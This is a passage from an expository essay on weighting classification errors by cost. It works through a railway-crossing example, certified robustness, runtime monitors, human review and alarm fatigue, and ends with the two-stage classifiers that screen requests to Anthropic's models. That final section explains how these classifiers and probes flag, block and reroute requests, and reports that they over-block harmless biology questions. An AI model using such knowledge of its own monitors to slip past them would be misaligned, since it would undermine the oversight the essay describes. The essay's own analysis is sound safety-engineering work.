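Xin and colleagues can certify an existing network this way, but they also train new networks to have larger radii where the costs are high. Their loss adds a penalty when the network classifies an image correctly but with too small a radius. For images with costly confusions, the penalty applies to each costly pair separately, in proportion to its cost. It also continues up to a larger radius than for other images.

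They tested this on CIFAR-10 with cats as the class to protect. The table shows the share of cats with a certificate against changes of size 0.5:

| Costly confusions | Training that ignores costs | Training with extra weight on cats | Training on the radius for each pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat → dog | 50.4–58.0% | 67.5–80.4% | 92.4% |
| Cat → dog, bird or deer | 33.6–45.2% | 46.2–75.3% | 80.4% |
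| Cat → any other class | 17.2–27.3% | 26.3–53.5% | 54.8% |

For the cat → dog pair, overall accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 65.4% to 66.9% for the methods that treat all misclassifications equally. The gain in robustness didn't lower overall accuracy.

All the columns fall from top to bottom, partly because an image has to pass more tests when more labels count, so the comparison with ordinary reweighting is more informative. Training on each pair's radius beat the best reweighted network by 12 percentage points when only the dog label counted, but by only 1.3 points when all nine wrong labels did. If every error on a class matters, a pairwise method gains little over a class weight. Xin and colleagues tried weights only up to 2, so a wider search might have narrowed the gaps.

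Protecting cats led to more errors on dogs. When all errors on cats counted, the cost-sensitive method mislabelled 11.1% of unaltered cat photographs, against 40.1% for a comparable method that ignores costs. But it labelled 44.3% of dogs as cats, against 13.6%. The cost matrix gave errors on dogs no cost, so this increase did not count against the method. At the crossing, the equivalent would be many more animals labelled as persons, which would delay trains.

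Stronger protection eventually reduces accuracy. As Xin and colleagues raised the weight of the robustness penalties from 1 to 6, the share of cats certified as robust rose from 22% to 81%, while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

They also compared their method with Zhang and Evans's, for a single pair and changes of size 0.25. The certified shares were almost the same, at 93.5% and 92.4%, but the accuracies were 80.9% and 61.2%. Smoothing also scaled to ImageNet, where the certified share of street signs was 84%, against 52% to 70% for methods that ignore costs. Its accuracy on all 1,000 classes was 53.4%, up to five points lower than with those methods.

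### The skin lesion test

A more realistic test used HAM10k, a collection of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. Xin and colleagues made malignant → benign ten times as costly as benign → malignant:

| Training | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found (recall) | Certified share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best method that ignores costs | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Best method with class weights | 81.8% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
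| Training on the radius | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

The improvement is large, but the network still missed 59% of the malignant lesions in unaltered photographs. A certificate cannot help those patients, because the network mislabels their lesions even without an attack.

The published accuracy, recall and precision (52% of the lesions labelled malignant were malignant) imply that about 17% of the test lesions were malignant. The accuracies are therefore about what a program would get by calling every lesion benign, roughly 83%.

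At the paper's own costs, the network's errors cost about 1.1 per lesion, mostly from misses, which is worse than the cost of about 0.83 from calling every lesion malignant. This is probably because the smoothed classifier picks the label with the most votes. With a 10:1 cost ratio and reliable probabilities, it should answer malignant whenever the chance of malignancy is above 9%. A robustly trained classifier still needs the minimum-expected-cost rule, which helped so much in the RAND experiment.

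### What a certificate doesn't cover

In these certificates, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than 0.01. Brightening the whole photograph by 0.1 is a change of size 5.5, eleven times the 0.5 limit, although anyone would still recognise what the photograph shows.

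Fog and blur are also large changes by this measure. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that common disturbances leave the true label intact even when they change the pixels greatly. A certificate for small changes therefore gives a railway no assurance about fog, a person half hidden by a signal box or mud on the lens. It doesn't cover the painted tarpaulin either, because the tarpaulin changes many pixels by a large amount.

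A certificate also protects against error only if the classifier's original label was right. Developers can check this in a test, where they know the true class of each picture, but not at the crossing. If the classifier labels a picture of a person in a dark coat as clear, a large radius shows only that it would make the same mistake on similar pictures.

An unfamiliar object poses the same problem. If the training images contain no mobility scooters, the network may label one as an animal and keep that label even when the image is attacked or disturbed.

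The cost matrix determines which class pairs training protects, so errors in it matter more here than in an ordinary decision rule. If someone swaps its rows and columns, training will protect clear → person and leave person → clear open to attack, and correcting the mistake means retraining the network.

Costs chosen for accidents may also be wrong for attacks. Zhang and Evans note that classifying a harmless program as malicious causes some trouble in ordinary use, while an attacker may gain only from having a malicious program classified as harmless. At the crossing, a saboteur might want a collision, but a protester might be satisfied with stopping every train. The railway should therefore ask who might attack and why before it sets any cost to zero.

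### Some classes are easier to attack than others

Many developers use adversarial training instead of certificates. They generate attacked versions of the training images and train the network to label them correctly. This doesn't prove that the network is robust, but it works with large networks. Zhang and Evans' objection to protecting all class pairs equally also applies to adversarial training.

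Adversarial training doesn't protect all classes equally. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that it widened the differences between classes even when each class had the same number of images. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), the gap between the most and least robust classes reached 40 to 50 percentage points on several image datasets and 80 points among 12 classes from ImageNet.

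Different networks tend to be least robust on the same classes. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) used images from a generative model to calculate the average size of change that networks provably withstand for each class. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs in the other four. These networks had very different training methods, so the main cause is probably that cats and dogs look alike. Two of the five ImageNet networks scored zero, to three decimal places, for their weakest class.

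Shah and colleagues also found that more robust networks had wider gaps between classes, which they describe as a tension between robustness and fairness. For safety, the weakest class's score matters more than the gap. The CIFAR-10 network with the widest gap scored 0.218 for cats, its weakest class, while the network with the narrowest gap scored at most 0.158 for any class. A railway that chose the more equal network would therefore get less protection for every class.

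A score per class is still too coarse when only some errors on that class are dangerous. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, use a confusion matrix that shows how attacked images are misclassified. They use it to improve the worst class, counting all its errors equally. The railway could weight each error in the same matrix by how harmful that error would be, and check whether attacked images of people are mostly misclassified as "vehicle" or as "clear".

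Developers should build the confusion matrix from images not used in training. Jin and colleagues found that the weakest class in the training data can differ from the weakest class in the test data. Methods that kept adding weight to the weakest training class increased this mismatch, so they could end up protecting the wrong class.

### Weather is a separate problem

Training against attacks can make a network worse at handling ordinary disturbances. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured this on ImageNet:

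| Training | Error, unaltered images | Error, natural disturbances | Error under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 20.87% | 58.06% | 94.06% |
| Adversarial | 32.18% | 71.41% | 70.32% |
| Adversarial, with extra labels | 26.70% | 66.43% | 32.70% |

The natural disturbances were 15 types of simulated corruption, such as noise and blur. Adversarial training helped against attacks but raised the other two error rates by more than ten percentage points. It also increased the differences between classes on unaltered images. Amerehi and Healy reduced these side effects by adding labels that show the network which images were altered, but ordinary training still did better on everything except attacks.

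For most railways, accepting more errors in fog to gain protection against attacks would be a bad trade, because fog occurs every autumn and a saboteur may never gain access to the camera's pixels. Before making that trade, the developers should estimate how much loss a day of work on each problem would prevent.

Weather also affects some classes more than others. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*). Detection scores dropped by up to 62.90% at night. Detection was most stable for cars and least stable for buses.

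The result for buses is uncertain because the fog images contained only 23 of them, against 2,134 cars. The bad-weather images also came from a different collection than the clear ones, so some of the loss may not be due to weather. The detection score also doesn't show whether the detector mistook a bus for a truck, which is tolerable, or missed it entirely, which could cause a collision.

Medical studies can have the same gap. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested two networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. One had an accuracy of 90.68% on clean images, but its robustness score was only 62.84% when the brightness varied. The results cover all nine classes together, so a hospital couldn't tell whether changes in brightness make the network miss tumours or only confuse two kinds of healthy tissue.

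An obvious remedy is to train on images of bad weather. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) describes using a generative model to turn ordinary driving scenes into foggy, rainy, snowy and night-time ones. One type of detector improved slightly, gaining 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 for pedestrians at night and in rain. Another type showed no clear improvement.

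For the crossing, the developers can include weather in the expected cost by measuring the confusion rates separately for each condition. Suppose the classifier labels 1% of people as clear in good weather and 5% in fog, and fog covers a tenth of all events with people. The contribution of person → clear is then

$$0.04 \times 10{,}000 \times (0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.05) = 5.6$$

per event instead of 4, and fog accounts for more than a third of it. A test with 400 people would include only about 40 in fog and find around two misses among them. The railway would have to collect foggy pictures deliberately to find out whether the rate there is 5% or 15%.

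## Placing runtime checks and human review

The classifier at the crossing will label some people as clear, however the developers train it. A runtime check can catch some of these errors before the train arrives. Every check takes computing power, money or someone's attention, so the railway has to choose which errors to look for.

The train already stops when the label is person or vehicle, so a check is useful mainly for the 8,917 events labelled animal or clear. Only 17 of these are actually people or vehicles, but they make up 96.5% of the total cost under the cost matrix. A second classifier therefore only has to separate people and vehicles from everything else.

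The check doesn't have to be very accurate to be worthwhile. Suppose it catches half of each kind of harmful error and needlessly stops the train for 2% of the other 8,900 events. It then prevents 29,750 units of harm on average and adds at most 1,780, from 178 needless stops at 10 units each.

### A small network that checks a large one

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) is an early version of this idea, designed to catch hardware faults. An accident or an attack can flip bits in a computer's memory and make a good network output a wrong label. To catch these errors, a much smaller network also labels every image. The system accepts the label if the two networks agree. Otherwise, the main network labels the image again and the system uses the new label, because a temporary fault is unlikely to occur twice in a row.

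The extra computation is

$$\text{overhead} = s + (1 - a)$$

where *s* is the checker's computation as a share of the main network's and *a* is the share of images on which the two agree. In an example that Li and colleagues give, a checker with *s* = 1% agrees on 80% of images, for an overhead of 21%. One with *s* = 5% agrees on 92%, for an overhead of 13%. The larger checker is cheaper overall because it causes fewer repeats.

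Li and colleagues reduce the repeats further by merging classes for the checker. They estimate how often faults cause each confusion, multiply this by the confusion's severity, and merge the classes with the smallest result. The checker can no longer detect confusions between merged classes, so this works best where those confusions are harmless, such as confusing a person with a vehicle at the crossing.

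The table shows the effect on four image collections. Coverage is the share of fault-induced errors that the checker detects, weighted by severity:

| Images | Classes | Classes after merging | Overhead | Overhead after merging | Coverage | Coverage after merging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 | 9.18% | 6.88% | 86.94% | 86.12% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 23 | 2.68% | 1.94% | 98.46% | 98.23% |
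| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83 | 27.48% | 24.02% | 67.29% | 66.92% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 186 | 36.91% | 35.56% | 76.40% | 75.19% |

When Li and colleagues gave every confusion the same severity, merging reduced the overhead on CIFAR-10 only from 9.18% to 9.11%, so most of the saving there came from the unequal severities. They had set those severities to 1 for the classes on which the main network was least precise and 100 for the rest, rather than estimating harm.

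The design doesn't catch ordinary mistakes. Li and colleagues train the checker to copy the main network, including its wrong labels, because every disagreement makes the system repeat the calculation. If the main network labels a person in a dark coat as clear, the checker will probably do the same. Even if it disagreed, repeating the calculation would give the same answer. To catch ordinary mistakes, the railway would have to train the checker on the true labels and stop the train, or ask a person, when the two networks disagree.

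### Correcting dangerous errors in medical images

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) addresses ordinary mistakes by adding two small models, built from decision trees, after an image classifier. The first uses the classifier's probabilities to predict whether its label is wrong. If it predicts an error, the second predicts whether the error is routine, such as confusing two benign conditions, or dangerous, meaning a confusion between malignant and benign. The system keeps the label if the predicted error is routine. If it is dangerous, the system changes a malignant label to the most probable benign class, or a benign label to the most probable malignant class.

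This takes 0.1 milliseconds per image, an overhead of 1.84% for skin lesions and 1.70% for prostate tissue. Dangerous errors fell by 34.1% on the skin images and 12.57% on the prostate images, but the two directions tell a different story:

| Errors | Skin, before | Skin, after | Prostate, before | Prostate, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malignant → benign | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |
| Benign → malignant | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
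| All dangerous errors | 220 | 145 | 191 | 167 |
| Routine errors | 94 | 105 | 479 | 487 |

On the skin images, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, while missed malignant lesions rose by three. That rise could be chance, but there is no sign that the method found more cancers. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted total of dangerous errors fell by only 6%, and if a miss is more than 26 times as bad, the total rose.

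The prostate result is better for patients, although it looks weaker. The system missed 21 fewer cancerous samples, and the weighted error total, at the same 10:1 ratio, fell by 15%.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates see the increase in routine errors as a good sign, because some dangerous errors have become milder ones. This is plausible for the prostate, where a doctor will at least look at a cancer the system has misgraded. But on the skin images, routine errors on malignant lesions fell from 30 to 27, and the increase came from benign lesions given the wrong benign label.

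Both added models use only the original classifier's probabilities, so they can't distinguish lesions that received the same probabilities. They also treat both directions of a dangerous error alike. A hospital should therefore compare the method with simply choosing the label with the lowest expected loss, which Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates didn't test.

### When another sensor is worth more

A check is only as useful as its performance on the cases that the first classifier gets wrong. Suppose the railway can add either a second network that uses the same picture or a laser scanner that measures whether something is on the rails:

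| Check | Share of all people it misses | Share it misses of the four people labelled clear | Misses left per 10,000 events |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second network | 1% | 75% | 3 |
| Laser scanner | 10% | 10% | 0.4 |

The second network is far better overall at finding people, but it would leave 30,000 of the original 40,000 in costs. The scanner would leave 4,000 because it fails on different people.

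An independent sensor is the better choice when the error comes from the camera image, because fog, mud on the lens or a painted tarpaulin can defeat any network that relies on the same camera. A second network may be enough if the first has a memory fault or wasn't trained on certain images that the second has seen.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a laser alone can't tell pedestrians from moving vehicles. A car that had to stop for every object would be of little use. This limitation matters much less at the crossing, where pedestrians and vehicles both stop the train. Even stopping for all 1,000 animals would cost at most 5,000.

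They also say that backup sensors can't deal with familiar objects that look unfamiliar, such as an overturned truck or, for a network trained in summer, people in winter clothes. This limit applies if the backup sensor feeds another network that has to recognise the object, but it shouldn't affect a scanner that only detects whether something is there.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses a related design that pairs a learned perception system with a separate safety layer that engineers can verify. The aim is to tolerate the network's errors during operation rather than remove them all beforehand. At the crossing, the safety layer could be a rule that stops the train whenever the scanner measures an object above a certain size. Engineers could verify the rule, but they would still have to test how often the scanner misses someone.

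### How to score a runtime monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures:

- Safety gain is the harm that the monitor prevents.
- Residual hazard is the harm that remains.
- Availability cost is how much less of its normal work the system does because of the monitor.

The gain and the residual hazard add up to the harm without a monitor. Later work, including *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), uses the same measures.

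How well a runtime monitor performs depends heavily on what counts as harm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that triggers an emergency stop. In 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera image with smoke, rain, noise and other effects. The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors on individual images and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of all images, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's availability by 80%. An emergency stop ended the drive, so a single false alarm could eliminate all the remaining driving time.

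False alarms can also reduce safety. In one test, a monitor checked emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejected a safe site, there might not be another, so using the monitor could be less safe than having no monitor.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the three measures to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor uses other sensors to check the aircraft's position and angle. Another checks whether the image has unusual brightness, saturation or detail, and the last looks for unusual values inside the network. The figures are shares of all 2,212 test images:

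| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good results rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

If rejecting good results is the only drawback counted, the monitor inside the network is worthwhile when an error is more than 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a good result. Adding the other two monitors is worthwhile only when an error is more than 4.3 times as bad. It is easy to believe that an error is that bad for a landing aircraft, but Dario and colleagues still consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

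The monitor inside the network did badly when the images were noisy. With the strongest noise, the runway software was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The monitor of image properties caught every error only because it rejected every image.

These scores count all errors equally, so a somewhat misplaced runway outline counts the same as a missed runway. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a hazard analysis to aim monitors at dangerous errors, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet explored this for machine learning monitors. The railway can do this by calculating the safety gain from its cost matrix. It should also report needless stops separately, because a line may have a limit on delays regardless of their cost.

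### Choosing 200 events for review

Suppose control-room staff can review 200 of every 10,000 events. The abstention rule assigns a cost to each referral, but here the railway has already paid for the reviewers and only has to decide which events they review. It's better to send them the events with the highest expected cost under the best automatic decision. Correct labels have zero cost in the crossing's matrix, so this expected cost is exactly the expected saving from a perfect, instant review. Sending the events with the lowest top probability works badly, as it does with abstention.

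The two rules put these events in opposite orders:

| Event | Person | Vehicle | Animal | Clear | Top probability | Best automatic decision | Expected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Large shape on the rails | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0% | 45% | Stop | 0.75 |
| Faint shape at the edge | 3% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 97% | Stop | 9.70 |

The confidence rule sends the large shape to review first, although the train should almost certainly stop for it. The cost rule sends the faint shape first, and reviewing it will probably prevent a needless stop. If there were at least 200 events of each kind, perfect reviewers would save 150 under the confidence rule and 1,940 under the cost rule.

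The saving from a review is measured against the best automatic decision, which may differ from acting on the most probable label. If the software acted on the most probable label, the train would pass the faint shape at full speed, with an expected cost of 300. A review would then appear to save 300, but the software could save 290.3 of that by stopping the train without a review.

Stopping never incurs a loss of more than 10, so 200 reviews can reduce the total loss by at most 2,000 if the probabilities are right. The reviewers' main job is therefore to prevent needless stops, while people's safety depends mostly on the decision rule and the sensors.

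The cost rule can also miss the classifier's confident errors because it relies on the classifier's own probabilities. If a person in a dark coat gets a person probability of 0.01%, the expected cost is only about 1 and the event won't reach a reviewer. Setting aside 20 of the 200 reviews for random events would hardly help, because with four such people in 10,000 events, the sample would include one of them about once in 125 batches.

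The laser scanner can help much more. Suppose it reports an object for 90% of people and 1% of clear events, and its errors are independent of the camera's. When it reports an object, the odds of a person versus clear are multiplied by 90, which raises the probability of a person from 0.01% to about 0.9%. The expected cost of the best decision rises from 1 to 9.9, and the event moves to the top of the queue.

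The control room has to pick the 200 events for review as they arrive, before it has seen all 10,000. The railway can set a cutoff that about 2% of past events exceeded, and raise it when the queue gets long. Fog will produce many doubtful events at once, so how many reviews the control room can do in a busy hour matters more than the total.

### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer needs the seconds of video before and after the trigger, the scanner's reading and the time left before the train must brake. The screen should also show what the train will do if nobody answers. It's probably better to mark the faint shape and ask whether it is a person than to display "97% clear", which makes the reviewer more likely to agree.

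*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stores past inputs with their labels and raises an alarm when a new input closely resembles an old one that got a different label. It also lists all the conflicting cases for human experts. For large networks, each check took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, which may be too slow when a train is close.

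The railway could adapt this monitor to treat person and vehicle as the same label, so that it ignores harmless conflicts between them. However, the monitor checks only whether labels are consistent, so it would miss the error if the classifier labelled every person in a dark coat as clear. The railway should therefore add the true class to past cases wherever people have established it.

### Delay and reviewer error

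Suppose again that a reviewer overlooks one person in 50 and lets the train pass. Suppose also that one answer in five comes too late and the train stops as it would have done without a review. The saving from each review then shrinks:

| Reviewer | Saving at 1% person, 99% clear | Saving at 3% person, 97% clear |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect and instant | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Overlooks one person in 50 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
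| Also answers too late one time in five | 6.3 | 3.0 |

Reviewer errors do more harm when a person is more likely to be present. The railway should therefore rank events by how much harm review would prevent after allowing for reviewer error.

Late answers are tolerable only because the train stops by default. If it kept going at full speed until someone answered, late answers alone would add 20 to the expected loss when the probability of a person is 1%, about twice the reduction a perfect review could achieve.

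The railway needs to measure the reviewers' miss rate under working conditions, since people who see almost nothing but empty crossings may look less carefully. It can do this by mixing old recordings with known answers into the queue. If reviewers overlook none of 150 recordings of people, their miss rate is probably below 2%, by the rule of three.

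## How the weighting changes a system in use

Control-room staff can look at only a few hundred doubtful events, but the decision rule acts on every event at the crossing. Suppose the railway stops using the most probable label and lets the costs decide. In 10,000 events like those in the first test, the classifier now misses one person instead of four, and needless stops for a supposed person rise from 40 to 840. The other errors stay the same:

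| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Persons labelled clear | 4 | 1 |
| Clear events labelled person | 40 | 840 |
| Accuracy | 96.65% | 88.68% |
| Share of person labels that are right | 83% | 30% |
| Share of stops with a person or vehicle on the crossing | 91% | 52% |
| Total cost | 61,640 | 39,640 |

Missing three fewer people lowers the total by 30,000, and 800 extra stops at 10 each raise it by 8,000. By the cost matrix, the railway has removed more than a third of the harm. Passengers and staff will mostly notice that this kind of needless stop has become 21 times as common. If the crossing has 100 events a day, trains used to stop for a person who wasn't there about twice every five days, and now they do so eight or nine times a day.

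### How a needless stop becomes more expensive

The new rule adds 800 needless stops but takes 30,000 off the weighted total for misses, so it lowers the total weighted error as long as each needless stop has a weight below 37.5. That limit is almost four times the panel's figure of 10, but it is based on only three prevented misses. If the true rate is one prevented miss per 10,000 events, the limit is 12.5.

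Delay alone can cancel the new rule's advantage. If the panel's figure of 10 for a needless stop covers only one train, it is too low for a busy line, where a stopped train holds up the ones behind it. If three more trains with as many passengers lose the same amount of time, the figure should be 40, and the railway was better off with the old rule.

The cost matrix also counts the 840th needless stop the same as the first, although people's reactions change as false alarms add up. Suppose staff can release a stopped train when they think the alarm is false. They had good reason to look carefully when 83% of person alarms were right, but at 30% somebody will sooner or later release a train without looking. The camera now correctly stops the train for 391 people, and if staff send three of those trains on at full speed, the 30,000 in harm exceeds the 22,000 that the railway gained.

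Motorists can also undo the gain. Each vehicle in front of a train at full speed counts as 5,000, so the gain is gone if only five drivers lose patience and go round the barriers and the camera misses them.

### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Hospitals have studied this problem for years, because the monitors beside intensive-care beds sound an alarm whenever a reading leaves its normal range. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, less than 23% of these alarms require any action, not far below the 30% at the crossing. Staff who hear too many alarms that require no action can develop alarm fatigue, in which they become desensitised and respond late, wrongly or not at all.

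*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compares nurses' responses to alarms before and after the nurses received a manual on handling them. Before the manual, 61.1% of responses were ineffective, meaning that the nurse silenced the alarm, responded late, ignored it or switched it off without looking for the cause. The manual reduced the share only to 53.1%.

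Nurses report this too. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

Most of the alarms needed no action, so an ineffective response doesn't necessarily mean a missed emergency. A heavy workload can also make nurses slow to respond, even to alarms they trust. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* mentions 566 alarm-related patient deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration, but that figure doesn't show how many involved fatigue.

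The railway can't take its weights from these studies, because nurses hear far more alarms than a control room with eight or nine false stops a day. But it can measure the same behaviour in its own staff. If they begin to release trains faster, or without opening the video, false alarms have become more harmful and the panel's figure of 10 is out of date.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

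Some false alarms do serious harm even when users still trust the system. In 2025, a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, put an empty crisp bag in his pocket. Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school's camera images for guns, raised an alarm. Police officers soon arrived and found only the bag, but he told The Baltimore Banner that they had first pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

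People had already checked the alarm and rejected it. The school system's timeline, published in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, runs as follows:

- At 7:04 p.m., the system sends the alert for review.
- By 7:06, two school safety officials and a member of the county police have reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7:17, the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
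- At 7:23, the first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Under the school system's procedure, a cancelled alert requires no further action. But other administrators also receive the notifications for their information, and the principal hadn't immediately realised that this one had been cancelled, ABC 17 News reported. Omnilert, which makes the alert system, expressed regret and stressed that its product sends possible threats for human review.

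The reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, but harm followed because the alarm could reach the police without the cancellation. The cost of harmless → gun therefore depends heavily on what happens after the classifier's mistake. Suppose a cancelled alarm costs 1 for the reviewers' time, and sending armed police to an innocent student costs 5,000. If one cancelled alarm in 100 still reaches the police, the average cost of a false alarm is about 51, nearly all of it from that one case. Halving the number of lost cancellations would then reduce the total cost almost as much as halving the false alarms, without any change to the classifier.

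School officials said afterwards that staff needed retraining, according to The Baltimore Banner. Sending the principal only alerts that the reviewers have confirmed would probably be more reliable. But when there really is a gun, this would delay the warning by a minute or two, so the school would have to include that delay when it weighs the harm of a miss.

### When the dangerous class becomes more or less common

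Very few students bring guns to school, so most alarms from a gun detector will be false even if it rarely makes a mistake. At the crossing, too, the value of the new rule depends on how often people are there. If the confusion rates stay the same and only the share of persons changes, 10,000 events look like this:

| Persons among all events | Misses avoided | Extra needless stops | Highest cost of a stop at which the new rule pays |
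|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.75 | 825 | 9.1 |
| 2% | 1.5 | 817 | 18.4 |
| 4% | 3 | 800 | 37.5 |
| 8% | 6 | 767 | 78.3 |

When persons make up 1% of cases, the limit is below the panel's 10, so the rule that was right at the original crossing does more harm than good.

The classifier's probabilities also need correcting, because it learned them where 4% of events were persons. Elkan's correction works with the odds of a single class. For several classes, the developers multiply each class's probability by its new share of events divided by its old share, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

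$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\,(\pi'_i/\pi_i)}{\sum_k p_k\,(\pi'_k/\pi_k)}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the old class prior and $\pi'_i$ the new one. Suppose a new housing estate raises the share of persons from 4% to 8%, and the other classes shrink in proportion. A picture that used to mean 1% person and 99% clear now gives

$$\frac{0.01 \times \frac{8}{4}}{0.01 \times \frac{8}{4} + 0.99 \times \frac{92}{96}} \approx 2.1\%$$

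The train should stop for this picture with or without the correction. The correction changes the decision for pictures closer to a threshold. A probability of 0.5% becomes 1.04%, which is above the 0.89% at which stopping becomes better than slowing down. A probability of 2% becomes 4.1%, so the train should stop at once, whereas before the correction the railway would have asked a reviewer.

To apply the correction, the railway has to know the new share of persons, and it can't simply count the classifier's labels. Under the new rule, the classifier labels 12.6% of events as persons when only 4% are. The confusion rates make it possible to work backwards:

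$$\pi = \frac{s - f}{h - f}$$

In this formula, *s* is the share of all events labelled person, *h* is the share of persons who get that label (95.75%) and *f* is the share of other events that get it (9.17%). If the classifier labels 16.1% of events as persons, about 8% of events are actually persons.

Both formulas are accurate only if each class looks the same as before, and the second also requires the other classes to keep their relative shares. If a wet autumn blurs the pictures and causes more false alarms, the second formula will overcount people. Staff should therefore also check a random sample. If the true share is 8%, an estimate from 500 events will usually be within 2.4 percentage points of it.

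The share can also change within a day. People might make up 15% of events when school ends and 1% at night, so the railway could use a separate prior for each period. But if the classifier already receives the time of day as an input, this would count that information twice.

### Classifiers that screen requests to AI models

Companies that offer AI models to the public screen requests for a dangerous class that is probably much rarer than people at the crossing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains its classifiers for the model Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four classes of cybersecurity request:

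| Class | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

Dual use means that the same help could serve a defender or an attacker. Confusing prohibited and dual-use requests does no harm as long as the system blocks both, just as mistaking a person for a vehicle at the crossing does no harm if the system responds to both in the same way. The most harmful confusion is classifying a prohibited request as benign, while classifying a benign request as prohibited is a false alarm.

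Many of the false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks anyway, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This has the same effect as the low threshold at the crossing. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

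Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company considered misuse potentially catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

A classifier that blocks a whole subject will stop schoolwork as readily as weapons research. In a small test by seconds0, an anonymous author, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test is unreviewed and shows the classifier's behavior at only one point in time, but the results fit the company's description.

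Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, has a two-stage checking system. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small probe examines the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a separate language model reviews only what the probe flags. If the probe flagged 5% of harmless requests and the second stage upheld a tenth of those flags, the system would wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless requests. The probe has to be sensitive because a dangerous request it misses never reaches the second stage.

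### Falling back to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. At launch, Opus 4.8 took over for every topic related to biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic, and Opus 5 later took over for biology. This makes a false alarm less harmful than it would be if the system refused to answer.

Suppose a company assigns a harm of 10 to refusing a harmless request, 2 to sending it to a weaker model and 10,000 to missing a dangerous request. If the weaker model gives a dangerous user no useful help, rerouting requests instead of refusing them lowers the probability of danger at which the company should intervene from about 0.1% to 0.02%. The company should then intervene more often, so users will see more false alarms, though each one will do less harm.

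The harm a fallback does also varies with the task. In its tests for *Made with Fable 5.1*, a model that came out in September, Anthropic scored any intervention on a computer-use test as zero. Some users also pay for mistaken blocks. Under the billing rules for Opus 5, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any output, but not for those blocked in categories where false alarms are more common.

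### Reading the published error rates

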